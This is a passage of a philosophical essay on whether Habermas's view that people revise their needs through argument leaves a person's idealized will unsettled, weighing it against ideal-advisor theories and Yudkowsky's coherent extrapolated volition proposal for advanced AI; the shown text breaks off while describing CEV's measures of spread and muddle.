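# Preference formation in discourse and the extrapolation of idealized wills

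## Background: idealized wills and discourse ethics

A person's idealized will is what they would want under improved conditions, such as fuller information and longer reflection. Some ethical theories, and some proposals for advanced AI, treat it as a better guide to helping people than their current wishes. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) held that people interpret and revise their needs in argument with others. If he was right, it is unclear whether someone has a definite idealized will before that argument takes place.

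The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes neighbours on a rural road who talk about the snow, find that they all have an interest in a clear road, and agree to take turns clearing it. Suppose that an old man who lives alone at the far end comes to the meeting wanting a plough to reach his gate by seven in the morning. A neighbour remarks that she never minded the snow itself, only the days when nobody came by. He thinks about that, argues with someone who finds it sentimental, and by the end of the evening is asking instead for somebody to look in on him when the road is closed. The plough would have satisfied the wish he arrived with but done little for the need as he now describes it.

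Suppose that, on the afternoon before the meeting, a well-meaning helper had tried to work out what the old man would want if he understood his situation better. Was "somebody to look in on me" already the right answer, or did the conversation make it right? If the conversation made it right, a different conversation, perhaps about ambulances, might have made a different answer right.

### Idealized wills

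Extrapolation means working out an idealized will from facts about the person as they are now. The Arbital entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a simple example. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator, but you find only lemonade and bring that, because you think your friend would ask for it if they could see what you see. You took your model of the friend's mind, changed only the friend's knowledge of what is in the refrigerator, and predicted what they would then ask for. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* has a similar case, in which Fred wants a diamond and picks box A when the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would carry out his decision without helping him.

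Besides more information, Arbital's entry lists two other improvements, which are considering more arguments and knowing oneself better, with somewhat more self-control. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, and believes the motive is kindness, might drop the campaign after seeing a printout of their own emotions that shows a good deal of bitterness. Both changes would go deeper than the one in the lemonade example, where the thirsty friend learns a fact but keeps the same tastes. The revenge example also involves a second person who talks with the would-be avenger, and the dispute with Habermas is more or less about whether that person is dispensable.

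One reason to prefer an idealized will to present wishes is that people can hurt themselves by getting exactly what they ask for, as when the juice they request turns out to be poisonous. Another is that people change their minds, sometimes predictably. Arbital's entry imagines the ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence and asking for glorious deaths in battle. It makes the same point to modern readers who would like to lock in liberal democratic values. If they would want to adjust their definition after further discussion, they would hardly want their first attempt to bind them a million years later. The argument is weak when the only risk is getting the wrong drink, and it grows stronger as the help becomes more powerful and permanent.

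Idealizing has its own risks, since a helper who sets aside a person's request may be wrong about what an improved version of that person would want. Arbital's entry concedes that even phrases like "know more" look value-laden, and that greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. It also says that giving vegetarians pepperoni because they would enjoy the taste most is unhelpful.

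The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV). He proposed that an extremely advanced AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, wherever these idealized wills agree. Where they diverge, the AI would leave people to their own choices. The preference for idealized over present wants extends beyond CEV's supporters. *Position* (2026) objects to letting even an extrapolated will override constraints such as honesty, but still endorses replacing the preferences people reveal with an idealized target.

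### Discourse and its rules

Habermas came to these questions from social theory and did not have such a machine in mind. He was associated with the Frankfurt School, a German tradition of critical social theory, and wrote for both scholars and the public for close to three-quarters of a century, according to *Jürgen Habermas* (Pensky, 2026).

Habermas used "discourse" in a much narrower sense than talk, to mean argument that aims at an agreement based on reasons. People usually coordinate on understandings they already share. When one of these breaks down because someone disputes a claim that others had relied on, people can stop and argue about it, each giving reasons meant to convince everyone else. The neighbours on the rural road are engaged in discourse as long as they try to persuade one another. A rich recluse who hints to the mayor that a campaign donation depends on the ploughing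 is instead using speech to apply pressure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sorts the rules of discourse into levels. Logic and consistency come at the bottom. Above them are sincerity and accountability: participants assert only what they believe, and on request they either justify it or explain why they will not. At the top are conditions that protect the discussion from coercion and inequality. For these Habermas borrowed a list from Robert Alexy's work on practical discourse:

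1. Everyone able to speak and act may take part.
2. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No internal or external coercion may keep a speaker from using these rights.

The last part of the second rule matters most for idealized wills. It lets people voice their needs without anyone's permission, though the same rule also lets others question whatever a speaker asserts about those needs. For example, the old man must be allowed to ask for a plough, but anyone may ask him whether it would really help.

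No actual meeting satisfies these rules completely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as assumptions that people have to make if arguing is to have any point, and which real discussions meet to varying degrees. The rules still matter in practice, because finding a violation casts doubt on the result. If the others learned that the neighbour who argued hardest for hiring a plough secretly owned it, they would have good reason to reopen the question.

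### What (D) and (U) do

Habermas built his moral theory, discourse ethics, around two principles. Both concern norms, meaning rules about how people ought to act.

The discourse principle, (D), holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could agree to it as a participant in discourse. The more specific principle of universalization, (U), requires that everyone affected could freely accept the consequences and side effects that general observance of the norm would have for each person's interests. For example, under (D), a norm that households take turns clearing snow from the road is valid only if all the neighbours could agree to it in open argument, but (D) doesn't specify what kind of argument could lead to agreement. Under (U), the neighbours must examine how the norm would affect each person, including what a week of shovelling would do to somebody with a bad back. A generalizable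 interest is one that everyone affected could accept as shared after free discussion of this kind.

Habermas at first hoped to derive (U) logically from the rules of discourse together with a weak idea of what justifying a norm involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost nobody, including his followers, thinks the derivation works, and he later offered (U) as a hypothesis. This is a serious problem for discourse ethics as a foundation for morality, but less of one for his view of needs, which could be true even if (U) does not follow from anything.

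Interpreters also disagree about what agreement achieves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads (D) as a test under which agreement reached in the right way is good evidence that a norm is valid but does not make it valid. Habermas (1998) wrote in *Communicative Ethics* that agreement on a moral norm helps make it valid, whereas agreement on a factual statement only points to its truth. He described moral insight as a mixture of discovery and construction: there is no ready-made moral order to inspect, but the procedure of argument is not up to the participants either.

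Neither principle defines what a single person really wants. Habermas thought that people's interests could change during discussion, though one could accept (U), which takes those interests as inputs, and still think they are fixed beforehand. In the same text he asks that participants be willing to revise their descriptions of themselves and others, and even the language they use for those descriptions. For him, then, the real wants that extrapolation tries to calculate may change during the argument.

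Habermas distinguished moral discourse, which concerns what is equally in everyone's interest, from ethical discourse, which concerns what a good life would be for a particular person or community. Whether a profession suits someone's character, for example, is an ethical question. An idealized will would include both the rules a person would accept and the life they would choose, and an argument that works for one might fail for the other. Several critics, including Seyla Benhabib and Hilary Putnam, deny that the line between moral and ethical questions is as sharp as Habermas needed it to be.

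### From Kant's test to dialogue

Habermas developed (U) to replace Immanuel Kant's test of universal law, which tells you to act only on a maxim, a personal rule of action, that you could at the same time will as a law for everyone. You can apply Kant's test without consulting anyone else. For example, one of the neighbours, tempted to leave the shovelling to others, asks himself whether he could will that everybody did the same, sees that the road would stay blocked, and picks up a shovel. Habermas called this kind of procedure monological, because one person carries it out alone, whereas his own is dialogical, carried out by several people together.

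The philosopher Thomas McCarthy described the change from Kant's ethics to discourse ethics in a passage that Habermas adopted. A person who can will a maxim as a universal law must submit it to everyone else, so that they can test its claim to be universal, rather than assume it is valid for them. Kant was concerned with what each person can will as a general law without contradiction, while discourse ethics is concerned with "what all can will in agreement to be a universal norm". In his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), McCarthy says more bluntly that arguments in a theorist's mind cannot stand in for real discourse.

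Habermas (1988), in *Morality and Ethical Life*, objected that Kant took the harmony between different people's understandings for granted. Ten years later he traced this to Kant's assumption that each of us can imagine our way into everybody else's situation. That assumption is plausible enough among people whose lives and interests are much alike. Where people understand themselves and the world differently, the person doing the imagining is likely to fill in the gaps from their own life, so each person has to test the norm from their own point of view. Habermas took over the social theorist George Herbert Mead's idea of ideal role-taking, in which whoever is judging takes up the position of everyone affected, and turned it from a private exercise into one that people perform together in public.

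Some critics doubt that the distinction matters much. Christopher McMahon, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds two readings of it. On the weak reading, people judge separately and their judgements coincide. On the strong reading, they make a single joint judgement. McMahon argues that this is incoherent because, if I must suspend judgement until everyone else has judged, I lose any reason to judge from where I stand. Another objection is practical. No discussion can include everyone a norm affects, least of all the unborn, so Habermas permitted advocatory discourse, in which some participants argue on behalf of absent people. But if two people may speak for everyone else, it is hard to see what they can find out that one careful reasoner could not. This seems a strong objection to the claim that dialogue is better at identifying valid norms, but a weaker one to the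 claim about needs. The old man revised his request by taking part, and he would not have gone through that process if an advocate had argued for him in his absence.

### The question

Does Habermas's view, if it is right, leave a person's idealized will indeterminate until the discussion has taken place?

One answer is no, because the old man's history, temperament and way of responding to reasons already fixed what he would want once he understood his situation, and the meeting was only how he found out. A helper with a good enough model of him could have reached the same result that afternoon. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help us discover, a large-scale version of this view that it attributes to much of AI alignment research.

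The opposite answer is that the old man had no definite will for the helper to find. Before the meeting, he might have come to want any of several things, and one of them became his considered will when he worked it out with the others at the meeting. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a related claim about AI systems, that interacting with them constructs people's preferences as well as revealing them.

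## Habermas's view: people revise their needs by arguing with others

Habermas made the case for this picture of needs in a few sentences of "Discourse Ethics", an essay from 1983. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People understand their needs and wants in the light of cultural values, such as independence, comfort or a decent job.
2. Cultural values belong to traditions and a language that many people share.
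3. So nobody can revise those values alone.
4. So nobody can revise their understanding of their own needs alone, at least where the revision touches the values behind it.

A need interpretation is the way a person understands what they need or want. "A plough at my gate by seven" and "somebody to look in on me" are two interpretations of whatever was troubling the old man on the rural road. Suppose he grew up thinking that only charity cases have people checking on them. He would then find it easier to ask for a plough, which is a service, than for a visit, which would feel like admitting he can't cope. He may be able to want the visits only once he and his neighbours see them as ordinary good manners, and he can't bring about that change alone.

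Habermas first had to show that wants are open to argument at all. The contentious step comes later, when he argues that because values are shared, people cannot revise them alone.

### Why wants are open to argument

Habermas discussed needs in *Legitimation Crisis* (1973) while arguing with the philosopher K. H. Ilting about whether reasons can settle moral disagreements. Ilting derived norms from demands. In his model, two people who want something from each other make a contract if each has a motive to go along with the other, and neither has to justify what they want. Habermas objected that this can't explain why a norm still binds people after their motives change. If one neighbour shovels another's drive in return for firewood and then buys a gas heater, under Ilting's model he no longer has any reason to shovel. Ilting added a fundamental norm that people must keep their agreements,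 but on his own account it's hard to see what motive anyone would have for accepting it. Habermas concluded that we can tell a good motive for changing a norm from a bad one only if the motive is backed by reasons, which other people can examine.

According to Habermas, an agreement people reached through free argument would express a common interest, because a consensus without coercion permits only what everyone can want. It would also be free of deception, because people would have argued about how to interpret their needs too, and each of them would have to recognize what they want in the result. He defined generalizable interests as "needs that can be communicatively shared".

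Interests that fail this test stay particular, and people can fairly settle conflicts between them by compromise if both sides have equal power. Habermas added that only discourse can show whether an interest really is particular. Two equally powerful sides bargaining over wages might therefore reach what he called a pseudo-compromise, because they shared an interest that they could not discuss while bargaining.

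Habermas rejected the idea that someone could simply study human beings and list their needs, because no theory of drives had made it even plausible that humans have an invariant structure of needs. He thought psychoanalysis was the best developed of these theories, but found that even it could not predict how far aggressive and sexual drives vary. He was judging the theories available in 1973, and their failure doesn't show that no such structure exists. The claim that needs depend on interpretation is much more convincing for company, security or respect than for water, which a thirsty person needs however the need is described.

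In *Legitimation Crisis*, Habermas quotes the philosopher Oswald Schwemmer's remark that people who deliberate together transform their desires and recognize the joint transformation as the fulfilment of the desires that brought them together. Habermas disagreed with Schwemmer about whether such deliberation has to start from an unjustified decision to take part. But something like the recognition Schwemmer describes seems necessary if discussion is to revise a person's will rather than replace it. The old man has revised his request if he goes home thinking "that was what I was after", but not if he thinks the others talked him out of it.

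### A seventh stage

Three years later, in *Moral Development and Ego Identity* (1976), Habermas worked the same idea into a theory of how people mature. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had described six stages of moral judgement, which start with obedience for fear of punishment and end with a conscience guided by universal principles. Habermas added a seventh, and the top three differ in how people treat needs. At stage 5 people don't discuss their needs, and norms are rules that let each person pursue private advantage without preventing others from doing the same. At stage 6 people accept that their needs are interpreted through culture, but they still treat those needs as natural properties of individuals, so each person can test a norm alone. At stage 7 people argue about how to interpret their needs as well as about norms.

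On the afternoon before the meeting, the well-meaning helper tries to work out the old man's idealized will. In doing so, the helper treats the old man's needs as they are treated at stage 6, as facts about him that already exist and can be consulted.

In the 1976 essay, Habermas also gave art a role in this. He thought that some needs have not yet been put into words, and that aesthetic expression can help people do so. A tradition then stops being a stencil that shapes needs and becomes a stock of possible interpretations, among which needs "can seek and find adequate interpretations". The words "find" and "adequate" suggest discovery, as does his 1973 phrase "without deception". Habermas apparently didn't think that conversation creates needs from nothing, since an interpretation can be a bad one. But he didn't say that each need has exactly one adequate interpretation either.

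The seventh stage adds little independent support for the view that needs are open to discussion. Habermas derived it by sorting Kohlberg's stages according to a logical scheme, not by observing people who had reached it. McCarthy reports in his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* that Habermas later wanted to judge the highest stages mainly on philosophical grounds, because the psychological evidence for natural stages does not extend to them. Someone who doubts that needs are open to discussion will doubt the seventh stage for the same reason.

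### Can anyone revise a value alone?

People can say new things in a shared language, and poets often do so alone. If Habermas meant that people can't think of new descriptions of their needs by themselves, he was wrong, since the old man could have come up with "somebody to look in on me" on a long walk alone.

A weaker reading is easier to accept. One person can think of a new description, but can't alone make it a value that others recognize or find out whether it survives unforeseen objections. Whether visits count as manners or charity depends partly on what the neighbours think. This seems to make other people necessary for revising needs that involve how they treat us, but it doesn't make them necessary for revising a preference between tea and coffee.

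The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in his essay "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), gives a different reason to think that words matter. He argued that putting a confused desire into words partly changes it, because the words shape my sense of what I want and why it matters, whereas describing a table leaves the table as it was. He imagines a man struggling with his weight who sees the struggle as a matter of dignity, until someone persuades him that it's only a question of which course brings more satisfaction. His weight and hunger may be the same as before, but he now understands his struggle differently, which changes the struggle itself, and he may well want a different outcome.

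Taylor says "partly" because he thought that people can articulate their desires badly or self-deceptively, so a desire doesn't become whatever its owner calls it. His claim is also mainly about what he called strong evaluation, in which people judge some desires to be worthier than others, as they usually don't when choosing a dessert.

This supports the first premise of Habermas's argument more than the third. The man in the example hears the new description from somebody else, but he could have got it from a book. Taylor did later argue, in "The Politics of Recognition" (1992), that people form their identities in dialogue with those who matter to them, and that this dialogue continues inwardly after those people are gone. On this view, others are important to what a person wants, but some of the conversation can go on without them.

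### Carmita Wood and the words "sexual harassment"

The best-known historical case comes from Cornell University. Susan Brownmiller tells it in her memoir *In Our Time* (1999), and Miranda Fricker made it famous among philosophers in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007).

Carmita Wood had worked for eight years in nuclear physics at Cornell, first as a laboratory assistant and then in an administrative job. A distinguished professor there kept touching her. He brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. Wood began taking the stairs to avoid him. She developed physical symptoms from the strain, asked for a transfer, and left when she did not get one. When she applied for unemployment benefit, the claims investigator asked why she had left. Wood was ashamed and did not know how to describe what had happened, and eventually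 said her reasons were personal. The office turned down her claim.

Wood took the problem to Lin Farley, who taught a course at Cornell on women and work. The women in Farley's course had already compared their working lives and found that every one of them had left or lost a job at least once because of men's behaviour there. Farley and her colleagues, among them Karen Sauvigné and Susan Meyer, decided to help Wood appeal and to hold a public meeting where women could describe such experiences. In the spring of 1975 eight of them met in an office to decide what to put on the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but none seemed right, because they wanted a phrase for a range of persistent behaviour, some of it subtle. Then somebody suggested "harassment", and as Sauvigné remembered it they agreed at once. The meeting took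 place that May. Wood's appeal failed, but the phrase "sexual harassment" spread quickly.

Some of what these women wanted didn't depend on having the phrase. Wood first wanted the professor to leave her alone, as anyone who noticed her taking the stairs could have worked out. Then she wanted a transfer, and later her benefit. But by the time of the appeal, she and the others also wanted people to treat the professor's conduct as a wrong connected with work, for which an employer might have to answer. It's hard to see how Wood could have wanted quite that while "personal" was the best word she had for her reasons.

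Fricker takes the case to show a gap in the shared means of understanding, which kept Wood from making sense of what was already happening to her. That reading favours discovery. So does the women's rejection of three phrases, since you can only reject a phrase as not quite right if you have something to compare it with. Some evidence suggests that different conversations reached the same result, because Mary Rowe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used the phrase "sexual harassment" in a 1973 report. But this may only mean that two groups of English speakers had the same words available.

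However, the rejected phrases would have suggested different demands. "Coercion" describes a manager who threatens to sack a woman unless she sleeps with him better than it describes a colleague who keeps brushing against her. A campaign against sexual coercion might have left out much of Wood's own experience, and the women who joined it might have come to want something narrower. Nobody can rerun the meeting with a different phrase, so we can't know from this case whether they would have ended up dissatisfied with it. The account also comes from people whose phrase succeeded, and they may remember the agreement as more immediate than it was.

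Part of what Wood gained was information that a well-informed helper could have given her. She had not known whether the professor had singled her out, or that so many other women had similar stories. A helper could also have suggested the phrase. But a phrase that only Wood understood would have been useless on the claim form. She needed other people to adopt it, which fits the weaker reading of Habermas's third step.

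The poster meeting was also not much like discourse in Habermas's strict sense. Neither the professor nor anyone from the university management was there, and the women were planning publicity. The philosopher Nancy Fraser calls such settings "subaltern counterpublics", in which people with less power work out their views among themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas came to accept, in response to Fraser, that a society may have many overlapping public spheres. Misgeld (1981), in *Habermas's Retreat from Hermeneutics*, warned social theorists against proceeding as if the members of a society had never raised the theorists' questions themselves, and the women at Cornell had raised them. The case therefore supports the claim that people revise their needs in company, but the women could have settled whether they had found a generalizable interest only by discussing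 it with the people who were absent.

### Who has the last word

In the 1983 essay Habermas also called the individual "the last court of appeal" on what is in their own interest, for the practical reason that people who take part in a discussion themselves are best protected against others distorting their interests. But he immediately added that others must be free to criticize the terms in which a person describes those interests. If others can correct a person's account of what they need, that person doesn't seem to be the last judge of it.

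The two requirements fit together if others may challenge a description but only the person concerned can accept a new one. In 1998 Habermas wrote that nobody can give another participant's "yes" or "no" for them, and in the same discussion he allowed for "interpretive intervention" in how people understand themselves. A neighbour may tell the old man that he is lonely and doesn't really want a plough. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Habermas thought we test what people say about their own feelings against their behaviour, as when a son claims to care deeply about his parents but never pays them any attention. The neighbour can likewise point out that the old man walks to the gate every morning to talk to the postman. If he still says no, her interpretation remains a suggestion, however shrewd.

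For this to work, a person's last word has to come after the discussion. Wood was the best judge of her own interests, yet when the investigator questioned her, she gave the description "personal", which she later dropped. Treating that description as final would have been respectful but of little use to her.

But the discussion also changes the judge. By the end of the evening, the old man has a new idea of what neighbours owe each other, and he uses it to assess the new description. His veto protects him from interpretations in which he can't recognize himself, but it doesn't help him choose between two in which he could come to recognize himself. It also offers little protection from a charming neighbour who wins him over without good reasons. Habermas answers that only the better argument should count in discourse, but that condition is demanding, and the old man may not notice when someone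 breaks it.

### Moral needs and ethical ones

In the 1970s Habermas relied on one kind of discourse to sort all needs into those that were generalizable and those that were not. By the time of *Justification and Application*, a collection published in English in 1993, he had separated moral questions from ethical ones, and both from pragmatic questions about how to get what one already wants. Only pragmatic reasoning takes people's preferences as given. Habermas thought Kant had failed to separate ethical questions from pragmatic ones, and gave this as a likely reason why Kant found it so easy to leave moral tests to the lone individual. Someone who sees wants as raw preferences will find little in them for anyone to reinterpret.

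The division changes who has to take part in the discussion. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Tom, who wants to go into medicine. To defend his choice as an ethical one, Tom only has to show that it makes sense given his background, talents and desires, not that everybody should become a doctor. Because these reasons are particular to his life, he has no grounds to expect everyone to find them convincing. He might still need other people to question his account of himself, but a sister and an old teacher would probably help him more than a representative sample of people.

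People then bring the results into moral discourse. In his 1998 version of (U), Habermas refers to each person's "interests and value-orientations", so people's views about their own lives enter the argument and others can't push them aside. But people may reconsider those views during moral discourse, since Habermas also expects them to revise how they describe themselves. Tom might learn from a discussion of how to staff rural hospitals that what he had called a vocation was mostly a wish to live near his friends.

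The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the moral domain as shrinking in these years from all norms and values to a thin set of universal norms, which override ethical values wherever the two conflict. Taylor rejected that ranking and argued that ideas of the good come before ideas of the right. Habermas seems to have made an exception for ethical questions that affect the future of the species, such as genetic enhancement, on which he thought universal agreement was possible.

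Much of what would go into an idealized will is ethical in this sense, including choices about careers, marriage, religion and how to grow old. For these matters, Habermas dropped his strictest requirement, that everyone affected agree. The argument from shared values still applies, but a person may have to argue with only a few others, who may know them well.

### McMahon's objection and Rehg's defence

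Christopher McMahon distinguished two kinds of dialogue, and neither seems to help Habermas. People who reach the same judgement separately need no dialogue, and if they must judge jointly, everyone waits for everyone else. McMahon (2000), in *Discourse and morality*, raises another objection to the joint version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a norm is valid only while everyone agrees, anyone who departs from it makes it invalid, so nobody can criticize them for breaking it.

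The second complaint seems easier to answer. Habermas insists that agreement doesn't lead directly to action, since people often know what is right and do something else. A neighbour who agreed to the shovelling rota and then stayed in bed hasn't withdrawn his agreement, so the others can still hold him to it. If he argues that the rota was unfair from the start, they have to listen to him, but that isn't incoherent.

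The complaint about waiting is harder to answer, and the philosopher William Rehg offers the best materials for doing so. His book *Insight and Solidarity* (1994), which predates McMahon's article by six years, defends the idea that moral insight is partly cooperative. On this view, I can't be fully convinced that a norm is good for everyone while you, who understand it as well as I do, have reasonable objections to what it does to you. Rehg's *Lonergan and Habermas* traces how inquiry moves from experience to a way of understanding it, then to testing that understanding against objections and alternative views, and only then to judgement. He adds that for Habermas, the community of inquirers matters here rather than the individual.

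On this account, nobody has to suspend judgement. A chemist can believe her own result and still not regard it as established until other laboratories have tried to refute it. Similarly, the old man can think the rota fair and say so, while accepting that somebody with a bad back may show him that it isn't. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, citing Rehg's later work, concludes that most of our moral rules are only partially justified, since we can rarely include everyone affected in the discussion. The arguments for these rules haven't convinced everybody, but they haven't been conclusively defeated among reasonable people either.

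McMahon could answer that these are still individual judgements, only better informed. That may be right about the validity of norms, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about needs, because the old man could decide entirely by himself at the end of the evening and still be judging in terms he did not have at the start.

But this way of saving the claim has a drawback. It makes other people necessary because they bring objections, new descriptions and news of their own lives, which each person then thinks over in their own head. Someone who knew the old man and his neighbours well enough might be able to predict how he would respond to what they told him.

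## The opposing view: a person's idealized will is already settled

Someone who thinks the helper could have succeeded that afternoon can accept nearly everything Habermas said about how people come to want things. The old man might never have given up on the plough without his neighbour's remark. But he was already a man who would respond to such a remark that way before the meeting, just as a sugar lump is soluble before anyone drops it in tea. On this view, the meeting gave him some information about his neighbours and prompted him to think about it, and a letter or a well-chosen book might have done the same.

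If so, it isn't enough for Habermas to show that discussion causes people to want what they end up wanting, because the result of a process can be settled before anyone goes through it. Suppose two players stop a chess game when White has a king and queen against a lone king and it is White's turn. The game could continue in many ways, but White can force a win.

Yudkowsky uses chess in a related way in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. A philosophy student advises a programmer to make a chess program play "good moves", which is true but useless. The advice becomes useful once the programmer defines a good move as one that leads to a won position against an opponent who is also trying to win. A program can approximate that definition without searching every line of play. Yudkowsky wanted a similar definition of what people would want, so that an AI could approximate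 it from a model of how each person makes decisions.

But the rules of chess determine what counts as winning. The old man's will is settled in the way the chess position is only if something determines which improvements to him count, and there is a fact about what he would want after those improvements.

### Four improved selves

Philosophers have proposed such improvements at least since Henry Sidgwick in 1874, according to Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013), who compare these theories with CEV. Later versions appear in Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986), David Lewis's "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) and Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994).

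| | What is improved | Whose wish counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | The person confronts their desires with the relevant available facts, repeatedly, vividly and at a suitable moment | The person's own, as it stands after this treatment |
| Railton | The person knows themselves and their circumstances fully and vividly, and makes no errors in thinking or in choosing means | The improved self's wish about what the actual self should want |
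| Lewis | The person imagines the option as fully and accurately as possible | The person's own wish about what to desire |
| Smith | The person has all relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made their desires coherent | The fully rational self's wish about what the actual self should do |

Railton's version relies on the improved self's advice to the actual person because the two have different needs. Someone who wants to see a film tonight has good reason to look up when it starts. A fully informed version of that person would already know and wouldn't look it up, but would still advise the actual person to do so. The philosopher Connie Rosati named such accounts "ideal advisor" theories.

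Smith expected all fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If he were right, it would hardly matter who had talked to whom. But this is a very strong claim, and the case against Habermas does not need it, since each person's idealized will could be settled even if it differed from everyone else's.

Brandt excluded some social influences from his procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. He wanted it to work through facts alone, without evaluative language or anyone's prestige. The neighbour could tell the old man that she minded the days when nobody came by, because that is a fact about her, but the man who called the idea sentimental could not have said so.

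The philosopher David Velleman objected in 1988 that different descriptions of the same facts may move a person differently. "The road will be closed for nine days" and "you will see nobody for nine days" might both be true of the old man's winter. Brandt could let the old man hear both, but Brandt would still need to say which description should weigh more if they move him toward different choices. This problem of wording is much like the one the women at Cornell faced, and it arises even if the old man never leaves his kitchen.

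### Why improve a wish at all?

David Enoch, in "Why Idealize?" (2005), asked what justifies using idealized desires instead of people's actual ones. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and the battery wouldn't matter. Most defenders of idealized desires hold that those desires make things good for a person, so on their view there is no independent answer for the desires to match.

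Sobel gives the best reply in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), where he compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers rinse the taster's mouth between flavours and vary the order, which they can do without any idea which flavour ought to win. These precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour. Similarly, a person who wants something because of a false picture of it doesn't quite want the thing as it is.

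This view explains the meeting on the rural road well. The old man wanted the mornings he imagined he'd have with a clear gate. He learned from the conversation that those mornings would be about as lonely as before, and his desire changed as a result. On this view, even a change in what he wanted for its own sake would be a response to facts that were already true before the conversation.

It works less well for the question of whether a visit is charity or ordinary good manners, because the meeting may change the neighbours' shared standard as well as his view of it. Sobel grants that desire-based accounts become more contentious outside matters of taste, though he aimed only to show that idealizing them isn't arbitrary.

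### Can the advisor know enough?

Sobel had himself attacked full-information theories in 1994. He argued that some experiences have to be lived to be understood, and that living through one can spoil another. For example, an advisor comparing all your possible first kisses could experience only one of them as a first kiss. Sobel considered an advisor who lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at once at the end. But remembering a life from such a strange position might be very unlike living it.

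Muehlhauser and Williamson describe his other worries about this advisor. The process might drive the advisor mad. The advisor's opinions might also change over time, so that the fully informed self at one moment disagrees with the fully informed self at the next, and it's unclear which to believe. Or the advisor might grow so used to perfection that it would judge the actual person better off dead.

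In a 1995 article, Rosati doubted that a single advisor could occupy every perspective. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, explains that choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves your tastes much as they were, while choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness means becoming one sort of person or another. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to adapt so completely to each that it would have no personality left with which to prefer either. Rosati also asked why anyone should care what such an advisor wants. A person without empathy may be no more moved by an empathetic advisor than someone who hates chocolate is by the cravings of an imaginary chocolate-lover.

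The simplest reply is to require less than full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments don't apply to an account on which the advisor knows only what the person is capable of knowing. To help the old man, the advisor has to compare a plough with some visits, but doesn't have to consider every career he could have had. However, somebody then has to decide how much information is enough, and what the old man would want might depend on that decision.

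In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers Rosati on the question of what kind of person to be. He treats personal ideals as part of what already motivates someone, so an advisor can take them into account. This helps if the old man already wishes he were less proud, but not if he has never thought of his pride as a problem.

*Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's outline of the dispute, finds that Sobel's argument depends on requiring the advisor never to err, a standard no way of judging lives could meet. A commenter there compares Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, with Bob, who spends it being beaten up by baboons, and easily judges whose day was better. Another commenter suggests that two lives may be incomparable if informed versions of a person disagree about which to recommend. This seems sensible, but it gives up the claim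 that a person's idealized will is settled on every question.

Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that CEV is less exposed to objections than the philosophical theories, because it only has to help an AI find out with reasonable accuracy what is valuable to someone, whereas the theories try to define it. They suggest a parliament, an idea adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the AI would simulate versions of a person extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and bargain. No member would need amnesia, and disagreement among them would be expected. They admit that the choice of members could matter a great deal, and that the worry about being better off dead remains.

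This is a reasonable defence against Sobel, but a weaker one against Habermas. An inaccurate method of finding out what someone values can still be useful if there is a settled will to find, but the dispute is about whether there is one. If the old man had no settled will that afternoon, the parliament's vote would decide for him.

In his comment on the post, Yudkowsky also doubts that the best judge of a life is somebody who has lived it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want his idealized will to count that as a reason to give him some. He would rather judge these possible futures by his current values. That seems right about heroin, but the old man's current values include the pride that made him ask for a plough.

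### How CEV works

Yudkowsky called what the AI would extrapolate a person's "volition", roughly their idealized will. The AI would model each person's mind in as much detail as it needed. It would then estimate what would happen if the person gained new knowledge or thought for a year, and how their opinions would develop over fifty years of growing up. The person should also become more like the one they wish they were, and the phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the calculation also includes other people.

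In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man called Fred decides to kill Steve and says he's doing it to protect others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he really hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

To describe how well or badly an extrapolation goes, Yudkowsky introduced three measures, which he called ad hoc.

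Spread is the extent to which an extrapolation gives several likely results, or unpredictable ones. For example, Fred may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on quantum events, unknown facts or calculations too long to finish.

Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, Fred wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a more serious case, in which someone knows they would prefer to be single if they married, and married if they stayed single. This person could not settle the choice even with a perfect forecast of both lives.

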